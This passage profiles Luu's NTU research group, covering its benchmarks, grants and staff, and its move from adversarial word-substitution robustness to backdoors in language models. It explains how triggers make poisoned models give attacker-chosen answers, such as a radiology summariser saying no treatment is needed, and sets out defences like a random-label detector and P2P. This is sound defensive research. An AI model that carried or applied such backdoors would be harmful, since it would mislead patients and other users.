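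Dwivedi also led two benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks for comparing methods. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023, covers graph networks in general. *Long Range Graph Benchmark*, presented at NeurIPS 2022, covers tasks that depend on nodes far apart, which are difficult because information moves only one link per update. Luu is third of six authors on the general benchmark and sixth of seven on the long-range one. Bresson is last author of the ICLR paper and the general benchmark, so the evidence that Luu was the leading senior researcher is weaker here than for the topic models.

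### Faster code and connected facts

Most of the group's papers from 2025 and 2026 are about large language models. Mingzhe Du, a doctoral student, works on the efficiency of the code these models write. Two correct programs can differ enormously in speed, and a test that checks only their answers would rate them equally. To find a repeated name in a list of a million, a program that compares every pair may need about 500 billion comparisons, while one that keeps an index of the names it has already checked needs about a million look-ups.

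Du's *Mercury*, at NeurIPS 2024, is a benchmark for this kind of efficiency. *Afterburner*, at NeurIPS 2025, tries to improve it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training favours those that earn a higher reward. Code suits this method because a computer can run and time each attempt. Luu is the second author of both papers, and See Kiong Ng, his former doctoral supervisor, is the last. Du also led *CodeArena*, a platform for evaluating generated code. Luu's page appears to list it under the name of an unrelated translation toolkit, but the author list matches that of the *CodeArena* preprint in dblp.

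Haoran Luo's *HyperGraphRAG*, also at NeurIPS 2025, is about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant material and gives it to a language model along with the question. Some systems store this material as a graph whose links each join two items. Such a link can represent "Paris is in France", but splitting a fact like "this drug, at this dose, helps patients with this condition" into pairs loses the information that its three parts belong together. A hypergraph keeps the fact whole because one link can join any number of items. Luo had already worked on extracting such facts from text in *Text2NKG* (NeurIPS 2024). Haihong E, Meina Song and Yifan Zhu co-authored both papers, and Luu is last author of both.

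### People and money

In early 2026 Luu listed three research fellows (Wu, Shuai Zhao and Yandan Zheng) and 18 doctoral students. Zhao works on security and Zheng on information extraction. Luo appears under a heading that combines research associates, assistants and visiting students. Thong Nguyen is one of the doctoral students, although his papers from 2023 and 2024 list his affiliation as the National University of Singapore. He and Ng often publish together, so the two universities may supervise him jointly.

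Several other students have their own subjects and regular partners outside the group:

| Student | Main subjects | Frequent partner |
|---|---|---|
| Chaoqun Liu | Multilingual models, tests for Southeast Asian languages | Lidong Bing |
| Guizhen Chen | Argument and reasoning | Lidong Bing |
| Siyue Zhang | Retrieval, questions about tables and dates | Chen Zhao |
| Zhiyuan Hu | Dialogue, planning, long texts | Bryan Hooi |
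| Huimin Xu | Mathematical reasoning | Feng-Lin Li |

According to Luu's page, Dwivedi took a postdoctoral post at Stanford, and Weishi Wang, who also finished a doctorate in 2024, joined SAP as an AI data scientist. Of the former postdocs, Xin Mao is a research scientist at ByteDance and Anran Li has a second postdoctoral post, at Yale. Dong, who finished a master's in 2021, moved to Carnegie Mellon University for a doctorate, which his address on the ECRTM paper confirms. Leilei Gan, once a visiting student, is an assistant professor at Zhejiang University. Some may have moved again since.

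The group's largest grants outside security are listed below. A principal investigator leads a project and is responsible for it, while a co-principal investigator shares that work. The amounts are for whole projects, so Luu's group may receive only part of them.

| Project | Funder | Years | Amount (S$) | Luu's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model architecture and language | AI Singapore | 2025–2028 | 4,900,000 | Co-principal |
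| Regional air traffic flow | National Research Foundation (NRF) | 2024–2028 | 3,426,215 | Principal |
| Language models for large graphs | NRF | 2025–2029 | 1,953,419 | Co-principal |
| Multimodal, multilingual systems for e-commerce | AI Singapore | 2022–2025 | 1,764,000 | Principal |
| Efficient training across languages | Alibaba–NTU laboratory | 2024–2027 | 1,135,000 | Principal |

The e-commerce project also received S$200,000 in cash or in kind from the internet company Sea Limited. The project probably funded FASTopic, whose acknowledgements list an AI Singapore award with a 2022 number. The air traffic project is the largest that Luu leads, but his list of selected papers does not yet include one on air traffic.

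## How did the group come to work on the security of language models?

Luu's group came to security through adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has altered the input to mislead it. Its first two papers on the subject date from 2021. The group turned to backdoors in 2023, when Shuai Zhao began to publish with Luu. In 2025 it took up jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. Luu had worked on security once before, on his protocol checker SeVe, a very different kind of software.

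### Swapping words for synonyms

Suppose a program sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Someone can make it misclassify a review by replacing words with synonyms, such as "terrible" with "dreadful" and "film" with "picture". A human reader would probably notice nothing odd. The program can't be trained on every combination of synonyms, because an average review in the IMDb collection allows about 6¹⁰⁸ of them.

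Adversarial training instead searches for the changes to each training text that most increase the model's error, then trains the model on the altered version. The search changes embeddings rather than words because embeddings can be shifted gradually. It must be limited to a region around each word. Earlier methods used a ball, which can leave out some synonyms, or a box, which includes a lot of space without synonyms.

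Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, used the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every permitted substitute. With three substitutes it is a triangle. Each point v in the region is a weighted average of the embeddings of the T substitutes:

v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_T v_T

The weights w are never negative and add up to 1, so the search only has to adjust them. A point halfway between "dreadful" and "awful" is not a real word, so the method adds a penalty that pushes most of the weight onto one substitute. In one test, leaving out the penalty lowered a network's accuracy under attack from 75.7% to 61.6%.

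The team tested the defence on 1,000 IMDb reviews with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. Under one attack, the network's accuracy was 1.0% without any defence, 72.5% with the best earlier defence and 79.0% with the new one. However, the new defence lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 88.5% to 82.5%.

BERT, the pretrained language model, lost much more accuracy on unaltered reviews, falling from 92.2% to 77.5%, though its accuracy under attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%. Dong's next paper with Luu, *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021), argued that adversarial training makes such models forget useful things they have already learned about language. Any fine-tuning moves a model's weights away from their starting values, and adversarial fine-tuning moves them further because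 it takes longer and uses altered texts unlike those from pretraining.

Their method, RIFT, keeps the original model as a reference and tries to maximise this quantity:

I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable helps predict another. S is the new model's embedding of a text, T is the original model's embedding of the same text, and Y is the correct label. The first term rewards the new model for predicting the label, and the second for keeping information from the original model beyond what the label already gives. In practice, training takes a batch of texts with the same label and rewards the new model when its embedding of an altered text matches the original model's embedding of that text better than it matches the original model's embeddings of the other texts.

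On IMDb, BERT's accuracy under attack was 74.8% with the first paper's defence and 77.2% with RIFT. For RoBERTa, a similar model, it rose from 70.3% to 73.5%. BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews rose only from 78.1% to 78.3%, so RIFT recovered very little of the accuracy lost there through robust training.

Luu is the second author of both papers. He also led a project, "Towards Robustness of Neural Networks Against Natural Language Attacks", which Singapore's Ministry of Education funded with S$100,000 from 2021 to 2024. The project's title is close to the first paper's subject, but that paper lists only Chinese funding. The second paper lists a ministry grant numbered S21/20, and the group's 2024 paper on backdoor defence lists one numbered RS21/20. These are very likely the same grant, and probably Luu's, although his own list gives no grant numbers. If so, money for research on altered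 words also helped pay for the group's move to backdoors.

The robustness work continued after Dong's time as a student. Luu lists two more papers on it from 2022, one led by Haiteng Zhao and one by Nguyen Minh Dang. Brian Formento led others in 2023 and 2024, with See Kiong Ng among the co-authors. The group therefore studied backdoors alongside robustness.

### Shuai Zhao and the turn to backdoors

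A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model, unlike word substitution, which exploits the fragility of an otherwise sound model. The behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. NTU's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025) gives the example of a model that summarises radiology reports. When the trigger is present, the model answers that no treatment is needed, even if the patient needs it. Otherwise it works normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem.

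The earliest backdoor paper on Luu's selected list is *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, with Shuai Zhao as first author. It appeared as a preprint in May 2023, so he and Luu were working together by then. Zhao was a doctoral student at Jinan University in Guangzhou. He says that during his doctorate, which he completed in 2024, he spent a year at NTU as a visiting student and six months as a research assistant. He is now a postdoctoral researcher under Luu.

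Zhao gives no starting date for any of these NTU posts. A preprint from February 2024 lists him at both Jinan and NTU, so he had an NTU affiliation by then. He probably became a postdoc in 2024 or early 2025, after his doctorate.

The group was also linked to the subject through Leilei Gan, a former visiting student who had led a 2022 paper on backdoors in which Luu took no part. Gan and Zhao shared first authorship of the group's 2024 defence paper, so both may have contributed to the group's turn to backdoors. The long series of papers that followed is mainly Zhao's work.

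### A detector trained on random labels

In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) considered a user who unknowingly downloads a model with a backdoor and then fine-tunes it on clean data. Fine-tuning all the weights may overwrite the backdoor. But many users lack the resources for that and instead choose a method such as LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

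The team found that fine-tuning methods that need less computation usually leave the backdoor in place. In one test on LLaMA, the attack still worked 14% of the time after full fine-tuning and 100% of the time after LoRA. But when the attacker knew the user's training data and procedure, the same attack worked more than 99% of the time even after full fine-tuning.

The defence uses the backdoor's strength against it. A model with a backdoor is usually almost certain of its answer when it meets the trigger, and the team built a detector that is certain of very little else. It works as follows:

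1. The user makes a second copy of the suspect model.
2. The user takes the clean training texts and gives each one a random label. A glowing film review is as likely to get "negative" as "positive".
3. The user trains the copy on these texts with one of the cheap methods. The labels follow no pattern, so the copy becomes unsure about ordinary texts. With two possible labels, its confidence in either is close to 50%.
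4. The trigger is rare and does not occur in the clean texts, so this training does little to weaken its link with the attacker's chosen label. The copy remains very confident when it meets the trigger.
5. Each new input goes to the copy first. If the copy's confidence is above a threshold, the system rejects the input. Otherwise the input goes to the main model, which the user has fine-tuned on the correct labels.

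For example, with a threshold of 0.7, the detector would accept a review with a confidence of 0.54 and reject one with 0.98. The team tried five thresholds from 0.6 to 0.8, and 0.7 worked best. The detector does not change how the user trains the main model, but it reduces accuracy somewhat when it rejects harmless inputs.

The table gives the share of inputs with a trigger that still produced the attacker's answer in LLaMA, fine-tuned with LoRA on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The older defences are ONION, which removes words that look out of place; translation into German and back; and SCPD, which rewrites each input with a fixed sentence structure. Their column gives the best result of the three in each case.

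| What the attacker knew | Trigger | No defence | Best older defence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | Rare word | 100% | 20.8% | 0% |
| The task only | Fixed sentence | 100% | 27.7% | 0% |
| The task only | Sentence structure | 70.9% | 44.3% | 29.0% |
| The training data too | Rare word | 100% | 22.6% | 0% |
| The training data too | Fixed sentence | 100% | 53.8% | 1.1% |
| The training data too | Sentence structure | 98.6% | 53.7% | 55.3% |

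The detector is excellent against rare words and fixed sentences here, but much weaker when the trigger is a sentence structure. This is probably because ordinary texts contain such structures too, so training on random labels weakens their link with the attacker's answer. In the last row, more than half of the attacks succeeded against the detector. SCPD did slightly better, but it reduced accuracy on clean inputs to 83%, against 92% with the detector. Results also depended on the model. When the attacker knew the training data, 38% of the fixed-sentence attacks succeeded with BERT, but fewer than 1% with RoBERTa.

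In one of the team's own tests, with BERT and the rare-word trigger, a fully fine-tuned detector let through only 1% to 4% of the attacks, compared with 5% to 8% for the version the team recommended. This result complicates the explanation. If the detector works because training only a small number of parameters leaves the backdoor intact, full fine-tuning should make it worse. The team preferred its recommended version because full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by more than a percentage point and needed more memory.

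Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the method on the largest models or the newest attacks, and that users must choose the threshold by hand. The method also works only for classification, because it needs a fixed list of labels to shuffle, which a model that writes summaries does not have.

Luu is the third of seven authors, and the corresponding author is Jinming Wen, one of Zhao's doctoral supervisors at Jinan. So the paper is better described as a collaboration between the two universities than as a project Luu directed.

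### Later defences, surveys and attacks

Luu's role is clearer in the next defence, *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), as he is its last and corresponding author. *P2P* addresses a different danger, in which the downloaded model is sound but the fine-tuning data contain a backdoor. The defence plants a second, harmless backdoor that the user controls.

Suppose the data have two labels, 0 for "negative" and 1 for "positive". The user takes 20% to 30% of the examples, adds a fixed prompt to each and changes its label by this rule, where n is the number of original labels:

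h(i) = i + n

"Negative" becomes 2 and "positive" becomes 3. The model trains on these examples together with the original data. In use, the system adds the same prompt to every input and accepts only 2 or 3 as an answer. The attacker's trigger pulls the model towards one of the old labels, so it has much less influence on the choice between the new ones. P2P also applies to tasks such as summarising, where the user adds a set prefix to the correct answers instead of changing a label.

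The team tried six attacks on LLaMA-3.1, each of which worked at least 94% of the time without a defence. With P2P, the success rate fell to below 2% on news articles and to between 4% and 11% on SST-2. On a set of product reviews it was still between 6% and 20%, although according to the paper's theoretical analysis it should approach zero under ideal conditions. On mathematical problems, tested with two other models, the rate was below 1%.

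An earlier method, PDB, had already planted a protective backdoor for classification, and P2P's main advance is to extend the idea to generated text. The team did not compare P2P with its own 2024 detector. P2P also requires the prompt on every input, and the examples that the user relabels may themselves be unsafe.

Zhao has led two other defences with Luu as last author. One, from 2025, uses a smaller language model to help remove a backdoor from a larger one. The other, UniFLE, appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2026 and, according to its full title, combines several LoRA modules.

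The two also reviewed the field in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024), which a journal published the following year. In October 2025 they and six others released a second survey, led by Man Hu, on backdoors that involve a model's reasoning.

Members of the group have published attacks as well as defences, including several backdoor papers by Shuai Zhao and a paper on jailbreaking image generators, led by Shiqian Zhao, at USENIX Security 2026.

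### Alignment with human preferences

Luu's earliest paper with an obvious connection to AI alignment, which means getting a model's behaviour to match what people want or value, predates all of this. "Would you rather?", presented at ACL in 2020, introduces a benchmark for how well models learn cultural values and social preferences. It is named after a game in which players choose between two options. Yi Tay was first author and Luu sixth of seven, so the paper is weak evidence that he was interested in alignment himself at the time.

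Xin Mao, a former postdoc in the group, led the later alignment papers, one at EMNLP 2024 and another at ICLR 2025, with Luu as last author on both. They are about preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which answers are better. The ICLR paper proposes a new loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) meant to make preference training as simple as ordinary fine-tuning.

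Preference training can make a model safer, but it can also improve its answers more generally. Huimin Xu's *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), which Mao and Luu co-authored, uses it for mathematical reasoning. These papers are therefore only partly about safety, and they have little in common with the backdoor work apart from Luu.

### Money for trustworthy AI

The largest grant on Luu's list is S$12,364,100 from CSA, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, for the Trustworthy AI Centre NTU from 2022 to 2026. Luu is a co-principal investigator, and his group's share is probably much smaller than the total. The centre's funding began before his first backdoor paper with Zhao, so Luu already had a formal role in trustworthy AI when the collaboration produced its first results. The centre did not necessarily pay for that work. The 2024 detector paper acknowledges the Ministry of Education and a Chinese foundation,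 but not the centre.

Luu is the sole leader of a smaller project, "Defending Large Language Models Against Biases", which DSO, Singapore's defence research organisation, is funding with S$504,000 from 2024 to 2026. The closest match among his selected papers is a 2025 study, with Shuai Zhao as first author, of how well language models predict an eye disease in premature babies and how biased they are. The study's title fits the project, but that alone does not show that DSO funded it.

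He has also worked on one policy project, a study of AI-generated advertising whose title refers to policy recommendations. He was its co-principal investigator from 2022 to 2025, and AI Singapore's governance programme funded it with S$299,904.

### Luu's own reasons

These dates do not explain why Luu chose the subject. He gives no reason on his web page, and he takes no position there on how dangerous AI is or how governments should regulate it. VinUniversity's profile describes him in the third person, so it is not his own statement.

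NTU's article on the backdoor research credits a team "led by" Luu but does not quote him. In it, the university justifies publishing a new attack by saying that others can then develop defences, a common argument in computer security.

The papers Luu has co-authored give reasons for this work. In 2021, Dong and colleagues were worried about spam filters and malware detectors, which attackers have an obvious motive to fool. By 2025, Zhao and colleagues were writing about language models in healthcare, education and finance, and about users who have to rely on training data from strangers. Both papers address deliberate misuse by people. Luu shares these arguments with three co-authors on the first paper and six on the second.

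He also co-wrote a broad 2025 survey of safety in language models and the agents built on them. According to dblp, the survey has 82 authors, too many for its opinions to be treated as any one author's personal statement.
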